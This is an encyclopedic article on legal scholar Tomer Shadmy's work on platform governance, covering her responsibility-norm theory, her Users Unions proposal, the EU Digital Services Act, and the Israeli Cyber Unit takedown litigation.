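# Tomer Shadmy: career and work on platforms, human rights and AI

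## Education, research posts and teaching

Tomer Shadmy is an Israeli legal scholar who studies how online platforms and artificial intelligence systems govern people, and how this affects human rights and democracy. She earned her doctorate in law at Tel Aviv University and has since held research posts at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, including one in its school of computer science.

She works on a problem in human rights law, meaning the treaties and constitutional rules that protect individuals. This law chiefly binds states, but a small number of companies decide what billions of people may post and what happens to the data about them. A newspaper can go to court and invoke freedom of expression if a government orders it to withdraw an article, but it usually has no such claim if a social network deletes the same article from its site, because the network is a private company enforcing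 terms that the newspaper accepted when it opened an account. The state may owe its citizens protection against companies too, but it normally has to pass a law first, and the company may be in another country.

Belic, Canfield and colleagues (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms*, define digital platforms as internet-based infrastructures that enable communication and economic transactions. Platform governance covers the rules, software and procedures that platforms use to control what users can do, as well as the laws that control the platforms. Content moderation, the part users notice most, consists of a platform's decisions to remove, restrict, rank or leave up what they post. The platform's authority to make those decisions comes from its terms of service, the standard contract that users accept to use the site and have no real chance to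 negotiate.

Scholars differ on how seriously to take that contract. *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance* takes it very seriously and proposes that courts hold platforms to duties of fairness and diligence through ordinary private lawsuits. Shadmy is more suspicious, and argues in *Power to the Users* (2023) that platforms use private law to legitimate what has become political power. In the abstract of her earlier article on Facebook, which a law blog reproduced under the heading *Facebook and the social contract* (2018), she had described terms of service, moderation policies and algorithms together as a new kind of regulation. Algorithms belong on that list because ranking a post low enough has much the same effect as deleting it. An advantage of the contractual approach is that courts already know how to apply contract law. But a contract lawsuit is mostly about whether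 the company kept to fair terms, not about Shadmy's question of why the company gets to write the terms for everyone.

### The doctorate and the idea of duties

Shadmy received her PhD from Tel Aviv University's Faculty of Law, according to Federmann Cyber Security Center's *Tomer Shadmy*, a short biography that gives no year for the degree. She later joined the center, which is part of the Hebrew University. In 2013 she held a scholarship from the Dan David Prize, an international award based at Tel Aviv University. Dan David Prize's *Tomer Shadmy* gives the project's title as "The Era of Responsibility", with a subtitle that presents human duties as a "complementary approach" to the usual talk of human rights. She also received the Buchmann Scholarship for Excellence in Advanced Legal Studies.

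Shadmy's research appears under the same title on two lists of grants from a Tel Aviv University programme on law, globalisation and the transnational sphere. The first list, *Research grants*, also includes colleagues' work on investment treaty arbitration, fertility tourism and cross-border human rights lawsuits. Four of those colleagues appear on the other list with new topics. Shadmy's title does not mention the internet. Judging by these grants, she seems to have begun as a scholar of what law can do where no single state is in charge.

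Discussions of human rights start with the person who holds a claim and then identify who must honour it, nearly always that person's own state. This works tolerably well when that state is doing the harm, but badly when the harm comes from a foreign government or a company with factories, wells or servers in many countries. A duty-based approach starts with what each actor, whatever its legal form, owes to the people it affects. An old worry about this approach is that governments invoke citizens' duties to justify giving them fewer rights. The word "complementary" in Shadmy's title suggests a different use, in which duties sit alongside rights and rights are not conditional on them.

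By 2019 Shadmy had developed the idea into a thesis about global regulation, which she presented that May at a workshop in Germany. Her abstract is in the programme, University of Münster's *IRresponsibility in World Politics* (2019). She observes that over the preceding decades various bodies had produced standards, ethical codes and legal initiatives to impose social obligations on companies and foreign states, and that many of these texts use the word "responsibility". They cover business and human rights, emerging technologies, serious war crimes and environmental hazards. Shadmy treats them as a single new paradigm of regulation.

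A norm of responsibility gives the powerful party in a relationship broad discretion over how to act. In exchange, that party must stay in constant dialogue with everyone who has a stake in the matter and take their views into account. Such norms also rely less on treaties or statutes that specify in advance who must do what for whom. Under these norms, every actor in the transnational arena carries social responsibility in proportion to its impact on others.

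A legislature that wants to deal with harassment on a social network could pass a conventional statute that defines harassment, gives the company a deadline for removing it and lets a court punish delay. Under a responsibility norm, the company would choose its own means, such as deleting posts or changing its ranking software. It would have to consult the people who suffer harassment and the people whose posts it might wrongly remove, and a network with a billion users would have far greater duties than a hobby forum. This approach is attractive because no legislature could write detailed rules for every product in every country and keep them up to date.

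Shadmy's boldest claim is that these norms are law. She argues, for instance, that corporate social responsibility marks a shift to a new form of transnational legal norm, whereas legal theorists tend to class it as good practice or public relations. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what one thinks law requires. Most of these texts would not count as law if a legal rule must have a court or a penalty behind it, but many could if it is enough that powerful actors treat a norm as binding and organise their conduct around it.

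Shadmy says the norms are law of a new form, but that view does not fit easily with the wording of the United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles, which set out what businesses owe on human rights. David Karp, a political theorist who spoke at the same workshop, points out in the University of Münster programme that the Principles give states a "duty" to protect human rights and businesses a "responsibility" to respect them. There would be little need for two words if "responsibility" already meant a full legal obligation. Karp also planned to assess an attempt at the UN to write a binding treaty on business and human rights, whose supporters presumably think the present arrangement is not binding enough. This does not refute Shadmy, but it means she has to show what the new form of law adds beyond exhortation.

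Mitja Sienknecht's contribution to the University of Münster workshop, on the UN and regional organisations, helps to show a weakness in Shadmy's paradigm. Sienknecht divides responsibility into a subject who bears it, an object it concerns, and a normative framework to judge by. Shadmy's paradigm supplies the first two, since the actor with the impact is the subject and the people it affects are the object. But if the actor has broad discretion over how to act, it also has a large say in the standard others will judge it by. Michael Zürn and Jelena Cupac, who also contributed to the workshop, differ from Shadmy on the ground for assigning responsibility. They think responsibility beyond the nation state depends mainly on capacity, whereas she bases it on impact. The two measures give the same result for a giant platform, but different results for a rich bystander who could help but did not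 cause the trouble.

The most worrying evidence in the programme concerns food waste. Tobias Gumbert and Doris Fuchs describe British supermarkets that used to blame careless shoppers for waste and have begun, hesitantly, to accept some of the responsibility. Their voluntary measures deal only with consumption at home, while European retailers still set trading standards and purchase contracts that make African producers bear the cost of waste. This illustrates the risk of discretion, which lets the powerful party choose where it will be responsible. Steven Bernstein argues that in environmental politics, spreading responsibility to actors other than states has weakened notions of responsibility overall. These are abstracts for planned chapters, and neither is about platforms, so they cannot settle the matter there. They do suggest that dialogue is a weak safeguard without some outside power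 to compel. Shadmy herself promised to discuss the "inherent limitations" of relying on responsibility as a leading concept.

The finished chapter, *The emergence of responsibility as a global scheme of governance* (2021), is 15 pages long and appears in *The Routledge Handbook on Responsibility in International Relations*. The working title had used the phrase "global regulative concept", a smaller claim than "scheme of governance". Routledge's table of contents lists it as the third chapter, in the part on theory, just before Brooke Ackerley's chapter on human rights approaches to responsibility. Two years later, in *Power to the Users*, Shadmy proposed strengthening users' position through "Users Unions", legal structures that would give them a collective voice in a platform's corporate governance.

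### Research posts and teaching

Outside Israel, Shadmy was a research fellow at Sciences Po, the Paris Institute of Political Studies, and at Harvard Law School's Program on Corporate Governance, and a visiting professor at the University of Turin. The biographies give no years for these posts, and the order of the two fellowships is uncertain. The Harvard post has the clearest connection to her later writing. Corporate governance is the study of who controls a company and to whom its managers answer, and the proposal for Users Unions addresses these questions.

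Her posts in Israel are hard to reconstruct because her institutional biographies are undated and inconsistent. The oldest is probably the Hebrew one that the University of Haifa's law faculty printed with the abstract of her conference paper *Decoding Platform Authority*. It describes her as a postdoctoral researcher at the Federmann Cyber Security Research Center and at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank on security policy. It also lists her as a lecturer in Tel Aviv University's school of computer science, at Turin and at the Interdisciplinary Center in Herzliya, a private institution since renamed Reichman University. This biography very likely predates the publication of *Power to the Users* in November 2023, because the conference paper looks like an early version of that article, with the same phrase about "quasi-sovereign" power and a similar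 plan for organisations of users.

The Federmann Cyber Security Center biography that mentions her doctorate lists Turin as a past affiliation and INSS and Herzliya as current ones. So does *Tomer Shadmy*, her author page on Lawfare, an American site on law and national security. The center's other biography omits INSS and Herzliya and adds a fellowship at the Hebrew University's School of Computer Science and Engineering. The same text appears in the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Tomer Shadmy*, her page as a member of a research project on digital human rights.

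| Biography, in likely order | Current research posts | Current teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Shadmy, Haifa conference paper | Federmann centre, INSS | Tel Aviv, Turin, Herzliya |
| Federmann Cyber Security Center, earlier version; Lawfare | Federmann centre, INSS | Tel Aviv, Hebrew University, Herzliya |
| Federmann Cyber Security Center, later version; Hebrew University of Jerusalem | School of Computer Science and Engineering, Federmann centre | Tel Aviv, Hebrew University |

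This order is an inference. A visiting professor can return, and web pages go stale at different speeds. But the move of Turin from present to past is hard to explain any other way, and a little outside evidence supports putting the computer science post last. The newest biography is the one used by Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Three Generations of Digital Human Rights* project, whose home page lists events in 2023 and 2024. The European Research Council supports the five-year project. Its head is Yuval Shany, a professor at the Federmann centre who has also written with Shadmy on Israeli government requests to remove posts. Her part of the project concerns protecting people's digital interests by means other than human rights law. Few of her earlier affiliations have firm dates. The Dan David Prize lists her at Tel Aviv University's law faculty in 2013, and the University of Münster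 programme still gave Tel Aviv University as her affiliation in May 2019. The 2019 entry could reflect her doctorate or her teaching there.

The two Federmann biographies also describe her field differently. In the earlier one, she works on digital technologies, global law and ethics, and asks both how to regulate new technologies and how those technologies regulate us. The later one gives her field as "Law, Ethics, and Computer Science" and lists more concrete topics: social media regulation, data governance, AI regulation, and AI auditing, which means checking how a system behaves against some standard. Her teaching had already shifted in the same direction. Her adjunct posts, which are university appointments to teach particular courses, are in computer science, law and ethics.

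The latest of these biographies lists Shadmy as a research fellow at the School of Computer Science and Engineering and at the Federmann centre, and as an adjunct professor at Tel Aviv University and the Hebrew University. Her research profile at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem lists three publications: the responsibility chapter (July 2021), *Power to the Users* (November 2023), and a conference paper on decentralised AI written with Katrina Ligett (March 2024).

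## Facebook's rules and the proposal for user oversight

In 2009, after users protested against a change to its terms of service, Facebook proposed replacing them with a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities. FindLaw's *Is Facebook's New Bill of Rights a Lasting Policy Change* reported that the statement would supersede the separate terms for users, developers and advertisers. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing Facebook in 2017 as a "Global Community" whose members could "participate in collective decision-making". The legal scholar Edoardo Celeste compared Facebook's terms with various bills of rights for social media users. According to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute where he presented the work, he found that the constitutional tone appeared intentional but concluded that none of these texts yet had a real constitutional function.

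Shadmy thinks Facebook runs a strange system of rights. In *The New Social Contract* (2018), she analyses the company's design, technology and rhetoric together. Designers often describe software by what it makes easy and what it makes hard. For instance, a "like" button with no "dislike" button makes approval easy and disapproval hard. Shadmy accepts this kind of description but thinks it is incomplete, because platforms also change what basic legal concepts mean. Her main example is the concept of a right.

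### Rights that bind nobody

Shadmy writes that rights on Facebook "protect the freedom to feel instead of the freedom to choose". A conventional liberal right protects a decision, such as what to publish or whether to leave a church. It applies whether or not the holder enjoys the result, and it often protects choices that upset other people. A right to feel protects an experience, such as comfort or safety. Someone who sees only posts that an algorithm expects her to like may feel free, although she chose none of them. If Facebook removes a lawful but angry post because it makes readers uncomfortable, it limits the author's choice to protect other people's feelings.

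Her second claim is that these rights "do not generate any duties", whereas rights in ordinary law usually do. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld argued early in the twentieth century that a right in the strict sense is a claim against someone. On his account, a holder to whom nobody owes anything has something weaker, such as a liberty or a power.

A shopkeeper has a right to her reputation, and a newspaper has a duty not to defame her. If the newspaper falsely reports that she sells stolen goods, she can sue, both sides can argue their case, and a court can award damages.

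Now suppose a neighbour makes the same accusation on Facebook. The shopkeeper can report the post by picking a reason from the company's menu, and she can block the neighbour. Blocking works at once, but the rest of the town can still read the accusation. Her report obliges nobody to act. Facebook checks the post against its own rules, and if it leaves the post up, the reporting tool gives her no claim against the company. She could still sue the neighbour for defamation, but that right comes from the state. In Hohfeld's terms, Facebook has given her the power to report the post and the power to change what she sees.

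A constitution that recognises free speech limits the government operating under it. Facebook grants its users rights, but Shadmy argues that the platform is neither accountable to those rights nor limited by them.

She adds that these rights work through code, whereas traditional rights work through discourse and interpretation. A litigant can argue that "reputation" should cover a new kind of injury, and a judge who agrees will give reasons that the next litigant can cite. A user can't make that kind of argument when a menu lacks the right option. She finds it alarming that most users seem unaware that any of this has a legal side. Their unawareness also weakens the social contract metaphor in her title. *Personal Data as a Human Right* notes that a social contract needs voluntary agreement and something like equal stakes, and a person who clicks "accept" to see her cousin's photographs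 has little of either.

Shadmy's account best fits Facebook's buttons and menus. Its claim about duties is too strong if it covers everything Facebook offers. The 2009 Statement promised that users who left could remove their content after a reasonable time, and a court could enforce that promise. FindLaw called it the most important part of the new contract. But Facebook kept the power to rewrite its terms. The Statement also told users that they owned everything they posted, then asked them to agree to the conditions on which Facebook could share it. The claim about code is also slightly out of date. Since 2020 Meta, Facebook's parent company, has had an Oversight Board that hears appeals and publishes its reasons, though in only a tiny fraction of disputes.

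### Quasi-sovereign power and the legal trap

In a later Hebrew book chapter on the "engineering" of free expression and the rule of law, Shadmy turns from the idea of a right to the institutions meant to protect it. She argues that the largest platforms set the limits of expression for billions of people through rules they impose on their own initiative, some open and some hidden. They manage speech with what she calls an engineering logic, which in her view undermines the liberal arrangements of democracy and the rule of law.

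A judge asks whether a particular person broke a rule published beforehand, while an engineer who wants less harassment is more likely to adjust a filter and watch the average. A filter that is right 99 times in 100 still makes a million mistakes over 100 million posts. The engineer may reasonably call that a success, but the rule of law is supposed to serve each person affected by those mistakes.

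In *Private Authority, Public powers*, a talk on the same theme, Shadmy divides a platform's internal rules into three layers: terms of service, user interfaces and algorithmic regulation. Each layer is harder to see than the one before. Anyone can read a ban on political advertising in the terms. An extra click before sharing a news story is visible, but few people would think of it as a rule. A ranking change that halves the audience for political posts may leave no trace an individual user could find.

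Shadmy lists arbitrary, tyrannical rule and the platforms' design of the public sphere among the risks to political freedom. On this view, good rules are not enough, because users who can neither contest the rules nor replace the people who write them still depend on the company's goodwill.

This is roughly what Shadmy means by "quasi-sovereign" power. In *Power to the Users*, she argues that scholars of digital rights have concentrated on particular rights, such as privacy or free expression, and paid less attention to the platforms' emerging political authority. Griffin (2023), in *Rethinking rights in social media governance*, similarly argues that European law's focus on individual rights fails to address collective issues, and that a human rights framework cannot deal adequately with discriminatory moderation or profiling. Griffin therefore questions the dominance of the human rights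 framework, but Shadmy still uses the language of human rights. She wants to help in "respecting, protecting, and fulfilling" users' political rights, which is the standard formula for states' obligations under human rights treaties.

Shadmy sees a theoretical deadlock over the obvious response to platforms' quasi-sovereign power, which is to treat them as public bodies bound by constitutional rights. In the United States, she explains, the language of constitutional rights has almost no application in the private sphere, because the legal tradition is organised around protecting that sphere from government. Europeans hesitate for nearly the opposite reason, since they want to protect the public sphere from private interests. She considers both positions well justified, but while they block each other, the companies continue to act as political authorities with few restrictions.

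Shadmy argues that calling Facebook a public body could also make matters worse, by giving the company the legitimacy to shape the public good by itself. People who think of Facebook as a government will want to give it a government's obligations, and those usually bring authority with them. For example, a company that must balance free expression against public safety must also decide where the balance lies.

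### Users Unions

Labour law restrains employers' power without treating them as part of the government. It combines protective statutes, such as limits on working hours, with a legal structure for unions and other workers' organisations. Shadmy proposes the same combination for platforms. Legislatures would regulate data protection, privacy and competition, and they would also create a legal structure for organisations of users.

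That structure needs two kinds of law. The first would require platforms to give users tools for organising. Unlike factory workers, who can meet at the gate, users are scattered across the world, and only the company has a full list of them. The second would change corporate governance to give the unions a voice in the company's decisions. Without such a law, directors would have little legal reason to listen, since users are not shareholders and mostly do not pay.

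*Private Authority, Public powers* does not specify what powers a union's "voice" would include. Suppose Facebook plans to show people fewer political posts. With only a right to information, a union would learn of the plan in advance but have no formal say in it. A right to consultation would require the company to hear the union's objections and perhaps answer them, and a veto would let the union stop the change. Works councils in several European countries hold some mixture of these powers over decisions that affect employees.

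In "Decoding Platform Authority", Shadmy wants user organisations to "oversee" how platforms make decisions, but in *Power to the Users* she wants users to have a collective voice within those decisions. Representatives who helped to write a bad rule will find it harder to denounce than an overseer would, and other users may start to see them as part of management.

She ended the talk by quoting the American judge Louis Brandeis on "participation by the many in the responsibilities and determinations of business". Brandeis wrote this in 1933, in his dissent from a Supreme Court decision that struck down part of Florida's tax on chain stores. He thought such participation was essential to the moral and intellectual development on which liberty depends. If Shadmy agrees with him, she would want users to help govern platforms even where experts would write better rules, because taking part is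 itself good for citizens.

Other legal scholars have proposed similar ideas. Garden (2024), in *Platform Unions*, treats platform problems as collective problems. She considers several popular remedies, including better privacy disclosures, more competition and payment for users' data, and judges them "at best incomplete". She proposes unions that would bargain with a platform over its policies, much as a trade union bargains over working conditions.

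Monteiro (2026) proposes "platform federalism", in which communities of users would have primary authority over their own affairs and the platform would keep a listed set of powers. A rule on nudity shows how the three schemes differ. Garden's union would negotiate with Facebook over the company's rule, and Shadmy's would have a say in the meeting that adopts it. Under Monteiro's scheme, a group for breastfeeding mothers could presumably write its own rule, within the limits set by the platform's listed powers.

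All three go further than the private lawsuits proposed in *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance*. Such a lawsuit could have helped the shopkeeper, but only after the harm was done.

### Would users take part?

Facebook has already tried a form of user democracy. Along with the 2009 Statement, it promised users a vote on major changes to the terms. The result would bind the company if 30 per cent of active users took part. FindLaw suggested at the time that the experiment might fail because of user inaction, and it did. In December 2012 Facebook held a vote on a package of changes that included abolishing the votes. About 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against the package. But Facebook had over a billion users by then, so a binding result would have needed roughly 300 million voters, and the company adopted the changes.

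This weakens the case for any scheme that depends on mass voting, but its implications for Users Unions are less clear. Almost any electorate would fail to reach a threshold of 300 million voters on a question about terms of service. Unions work through representatives, and most trade unions rely on a small core of active members. Low turnout would still raise doubts about legitimacy, however. If a few thousand enthusiasts elect the users' representatives, Facebook can fairly ask whom they represent, and an organised political faction could easily win the election.

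The comparison with labour also has a weak point. Workers can strike, and their employer loses money each day they do. Users could boycott Facebook together, but each would lose touch with friends or customers while waiting for the others to join. A users' union would therefore depend more than a trade union on powers granted by statute, and Shadmy says that legislation is necessary.

Capture is probably the more serious danger. *Actually Existing Platform Self-constraint … Up to a Point* warns that Meta's Oversight Board may insulate the company and its executives from pressure they ought to feel. It also cites Flew and Gillett, who describe the Board as "pre-emptive self-regulation" that hinders the growth of a regulatory framework for platforms as a whole. A weak Users Union could serve the same purpose, and the company could also say that its users had agreed.

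The requirement that platforms supply the organising tools makes this worse, because a company that designs the membership page and the messaging system can make a troublesome union very hard to find. American labour law has forbidden employers to dominate or finance their workers' unions since 1935. A law on Users Unions would need a similar rule, and probably an outside body to run the elections.

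Companies' own speech rights are a further obstacle, mainly in the United States. American platforms are largely unregulated, according to *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*. The First Amendment gives them extensive free-speech protection, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for much of what users post. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed.

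A statute that gave a union a veto over Facebook's moderation rules would therefore face a strong constitutional challenge, because it would let outsiders decide what the company expresses through its feed. Shadmy's plan is somewhat protected from this challenge because it would change who takes part in decisions without dictating what the company publishes. Garden's plan may be safer still if it requires the company to bargain but lets it refuse a deal. A weaker union would carry less constitutional risk, but it would probably also change less.

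### Oversight under the Digital Services Act

The European Union has taken a different route with its Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Platforms must give reasons when they remove a post, and all but the smallest must also handle complaints about the decision. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create, such as those to fundamental rights and civic debate, and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

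The Act also requires platforms to have due regard to users' fundamental rights when they enforce their terms. Shadmy's 2018 claim that users' rights place no limit on the platform is therefore no longer true of European law. *Personal Data as a Human Right* cites her for the view that states have little ability to regulate platforms, which also looks less secure than it did. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, for the misleading design of its "verified" accounts, a defective archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data.

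None of those breaches was about who makes X's rules. Monteiro criticises this whole style of regulation, which uses procedures and reports to try to align platforms with the public interest. In his view, it deals with how platforms govern but ignores who governs, and so capitulates to platform rule. That seems too harsh about what users gain, since a person who gets reasons and an appeal is better off than one who gets neither. But his point about power is hard to answer, because the company still writes both the rules and the first draft of the assessment of their risks.

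Jankov (2026), in *When Platforms Judge*, asks whether a platform that removes content under a statutory duty to prevent harm is still only moderating speech or is exercising a form of delegated jurisdiction. If it is exercising jurisdiction, the law has given a private company a public task and, with it, some claim to define the public good, which is close to what Shadmy feared from treating platforms as public bodies.

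The Act gives users' organisations a modest role. A user can authorise a non-profit body to exercise rights under the Act on her behalf, and the preamble encourages the largest platforms to involve users' representatives in their risk assessments where appropriate. A users' association could already use both provisions. It could help its members appeal against the removal of their posts, but it would have no vote on the platform's rules for removing posts.

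## Israeli government requests to remove posts

Governments can also use a platform's private rules. In September 2015, Israel's Justice Ministry created a Cyber Unit inside the State Attorney's Office. The unit sends Facebook and other companies thousands of takedown requests a year, and the companies usually remove the posts under their own terms of service, without a court order. Two Israeli organisations challenged the practice in the High Court and lost in April 2021. Eleven days later, Shadmy and Shany published a detailed criticism of the decision, *Protection Gaps in Public Law Governing Cyberspace* (2021).

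### The voluntary track

Israeli law lets judges order the removal of a few kinds of online content, such as illegal gambling, drug trafficking and the activity of terrorist organisations. It had no such procedure for most incitement, hate speech or bullying. The "Facebook bill" would have let courts order removal in those cases, but the big platforms resisted it, and it failed in 2018 after Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for it to be blocked. Without a court procedure for this content, the Cyber Unit used what it calls the "voluntary" track.

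A security agency usually flags the post. An examiner at the Unit checks whether it appears to break Israeli criminal law, and a designated lawyer then examines it again. Israel's High Court of Justice set out the conditions in the Unit's internal procedure in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021). The post must appear to be a crime and break the platform's terms, and the reasons for reporting it must outweigh freedom of expression. Under the procedure, the Unit may not "demand" removal, so the platform makes the final decision. Several platforms give the Unit's reports priority over other people's reports.

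Suppose a man in Haifa posts a song that seems to praise a stabbing. The Unit's lawyers think it is incitement and tell Facebook that it breaks the company's rule against praising violence. Facebook deletes the song and tells him he broke its community standards. No judge has reviewed the song, and the man doesn't know the state was involved.

Shadmy and Shany report that platforms accept about 90 per cent of the Unit's requests. In 2018, 99 per cent of requests concerned terrorism and incitement to violence. Facebook received 87 per cent of them and Twitter 8 per cent. The judgment gives yearly figures:

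| Year | Reports sent | Share of reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,241 | 76.5% |
| 2017 | 12,351 | 88% |
| 2018 | 14,283 | 92% |
| 2019 | 19,606 | 90% |

The number of posts is probably much higher than the number of reports, because one report can contain tens or even hundreds of links.

### The judgment in Adalah v. Cyber Unit

The petitioners were Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel. They argued that the Unit infringes freedom of expression and due process by deciding what counts as a crime without going to court or hearing from the person who wrote the post. They also argued that no statute authorises the Unit to make these decisions. The state answered that the Unit exercises no governmental power, since anyone can report a post and the platform is free to leave it up.

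Justice Hanan Melcer, who wrote the leading opinion, rejected the state's answer. The government, unlike an ordinary user, can threaten Facebook with new legislation, and Melcer thought this "sword of coercive regulation" might influence the company. He cited a 1951 case in which an education official had "requested" that a private school not employ a teacher, and the court treated the request as an order. Melcer considered global platforms much harder to intimidate than a school, but the possibility of pressure was enough for him to call the requests governmental acts, which need some legal authority.

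Melcer based that authority on a section of Israel's Basic Law on the government, which allows the government to do anything lawful that no statute assigns to another body. This residual power cannot justify infringing a basic right, so the case depended on whether the requests infringed one. Melcer held that the petitioners had not proved this and voted to dismiss the petition. He also wrote that the Unit stayed within the law "at times just barely". He told it to publish its procedure, said it should address its poor record-keeping, and recommended that the state consider specific legislation and outside oversight.

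Sources disagree on whether President Esther Hayut concurred or dissented. The Library of Congress, in *Israel* (2021), and Shadmy and Shany list her as concurring, but the abstract published with the English translation of the judgment calls her opinion a dissent. She agreed that the petition should fail and that the requests were governmental acts, but she would have dismissed the case at the threshold because the platforms were not parties and too many facts were missing to decide whether the Unit infringed anyone's rights. "Concurring in the result" is probably the fairest label. Her approach would have left the legality of the voluntary track open, whereas Melcer's opinion, which Justice Alex Stein joined, gave the track a legal basis.

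### Evidence that users cannot see

Melcer wanted at least one example of a lawful post that had disappeared because of the Unit. Shadmy and Shany reply that the track itself hides such examples. The man in Haifa knows that Facebook deleted his song, but not who reported it. They call this arrangement between government and platform an "invisible handshake". Companies' transparency reports help only a little. Meta has disclosed restricting 51 items that the State Attorney's Office reported for allegedly breaching a court order on a police officer's identity, but such counts cover posts restricted under local law, not posts removed under Meta's own rules.

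Hayut came close to making the same objection. She wrote that the Unit, not the petitioners, was at fault for the missing data, and that the Unit apparently kept no database of all the posts it reported. In the court's defence, the petitioners had not focused on transparency or asked for an order to disclose records. But such an order would have achieved little if the Unit had not kept the records. One website operator, Lori Shem Tov, did say that the Unit had caused removals from her site. She asked to join the case but did not attend the hearing, and the court did not admit her as a party.

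Journalists have since obtained some of the missing evidence. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) describes company records of Israeli requests to remove posts that supported Iran, mourned its leader Ali Khamenei, showed missile impacts or expressed outrage at an Israeli minister's storming of the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Some requests cited only Meta's rules, not Israeli law.

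This matters because Melcer had written that the Unit would clearly need express authorisation to use security enforcement against protected political messages. A court would have to see the posts, and the Unit may have made a legal finding that it left out of the request. But a new petitioner would no longer have to argue from principle alone. Meta told The Intercept that it assesses every report under its own policies, whoever sends it.

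### Bots and foreign users

Melcer also reasoned that constitutional rights belong to a "person", and that much of the removed material might have come from bots and fake accounts. Shadmy and Shany answer that there are people behind many of those accounts. They wrote that in 2021 artificial intelligence was "hardly responsible for generating new social media content". Software mostly spread what people had written, so deleting a bot's post often meant deleting someone's anonymous speech. Shadmy and Shany think such speech deserves protection, especially when governments and companies monitor so much of what people do online.

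Their factual premise no longer holds, because AI systems can now write posts and produce images at almost no cost, and can run accounts that argue with strangers all day without a person typing. Israel's State Comptroller warns in *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026) that AI is making covert foreign influence, led mainly by Iran, harder to deal with.

The argument about anonymous human speech still applies, though to a smaller share of accounts. A woman who asks a chatbot to polish her post about a checkpoint, then publishes it under a false name, has still chosen what to say. A foreign intelligence service that has software write ten thousand posts in the voices of invented Israelis has a far weaker claim to free expression. A court cannot tell which kind of case it is dealing with from a general estimate that many accounts are bots. Readers also lose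 something when a post is removed, as the petitioners pointed out, and their interest in reading it does not depend on who or what wrote it.

Melcer doubted that Israel's Basic Law protects foreign users, such as a person abroad who calls for violence against an Israeli embassy. Shadmy and Shany reply that, on some interpretations of international human rights law, a state can be responsible for measures aimed at an individual outside its territory. They add that some of these users presumably live in the occupied territories, where Israel is bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights under mainstream interpretations. Shany sat until 2020 on the UN committee that monitors that treaty. Shadmy and Shany also ask how the Unit can enforce Israeli criminal law against foreigners whom Israeli constitutional law does not protect. The question is good but perhaps not decisive,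 since states sometimes punish attacks on their security that were planned abroad.

Leaked figures suggest that the court guessed correctly about where the users lived, at least for later years, although Keller (2022), in *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable?*, calls the guess "a weird assumption, factually". Ahmed, Rodelo and colleagues (2025), in *Leaked Data Reveals Massive Israeli Campaign to Remove Pro-Palestine Posts*, analysed internal Meta data for the American outlet Drop Site News. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, only 1.3 per cent of Israel's requests concerned users in Israel, compared with 21.1 per cent in Egypt, 16.6 per cent in Jordan and 15.6 per cent in Palestine. The reach of Israel's constitution is therefore a real problem for most of the people affected, but about one in six requests concerned users in Palestine, where Shadmy and Shany's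 treaty argument is strongest.

### Who is responsible for a removal

Melcer described the relationship between the state, the platform and the user as a triangle. Because the platform removes the post at its own discretion, he concluded, "it cannot be said that it is the state that infringes the right". Shadmy and Shany find this hard to reconcile with the first half of his opinion, where he called the requests governmental acts because of the state's power over platforms. They add that Israel has no equivalent of America's Section 230, so a company that ignores a notice from the State Attorney's Office risks civil or even criminal liability. A state also has a positive duty to protect people's rights, and asking a company to infringe them is hardly consistent with that duty.

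Melcer's position is more consistent than his critics allow. He could say that possible influence is enough to require some legal authority, while an infringement requires proof of actual influence. But this distinction does not answer their argument about positive duties, and the evidence of influence has grown.

Before the judgment, platforms rejected about one request in ten. During the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, the Unit sent more than 1,500 requests in ten days, and *Who gets to define incitement?* (Auslender, 2021) reported a 50 per cent drop in approvals. These refusals suggest that platforms judged the requests independently, but leaked Meta data suggest otherwise. According to Drop Site News, Meta complied with 94 per cent of Israel's requests after October 2023 and removed more than 90,000 posts, taking 30 seconds on average. Every request used the same complaint text, whatever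 the posts contained, and whistleblowers said that Meta skipped its usual human review. A high success rate alone proves little, because it could also result from reporting only obvious violations, but that would not as easily explain the 30-second average or the identical complaint text.

Shadmy and Shany also criticise the court for treating Facebook's Oversight Board as a remedy. The judgment is less explicit about this than they suggest. Melcer describes the Board as a new way to challenge removals and says much later that people harmed have "other remedies", including against the platforms. Their objection holds either way, because the Board takes only a handful of borderline cases from many thousands of appeals. Keller counts 21 Board decisions in 2021, while the Unit had sent 19,606 reports in 2019. The Board can interpret Meta's rules generously, but it cannot order the Unit to stop.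 Lawsuits against platforms offer little more. Keller notes that dozens of American users had sued to get their posts reinstated and none had won. German courts, she adds, demand fair procedures from Facebook but still let it remove lawful speech.

### Keller on speed and courts

Keller, a former Google lawyer who directed a Stanford programme on platform regulation, compares the Israeli case with *Bantam Books*, a 1963 decision of the US Supreme Court. A Rhode Island commission had sent intimidating notices to book distributors, who then withdrew books. The court held this unconstitutional, partly because no judge supervised the commission. The Cyber Unit makes no open threats, which would complicate a challenge even in the United States.

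She thinks it is a mistake to ask whether platforms feel coerced, because a company that cares little about a post may delete it willingly, and the post's author loses just as much. Platforms also wrote many of their speech rules under government pressure, so asking whether a post breaks those rules doesn't separate what the company wants from what the state wants.

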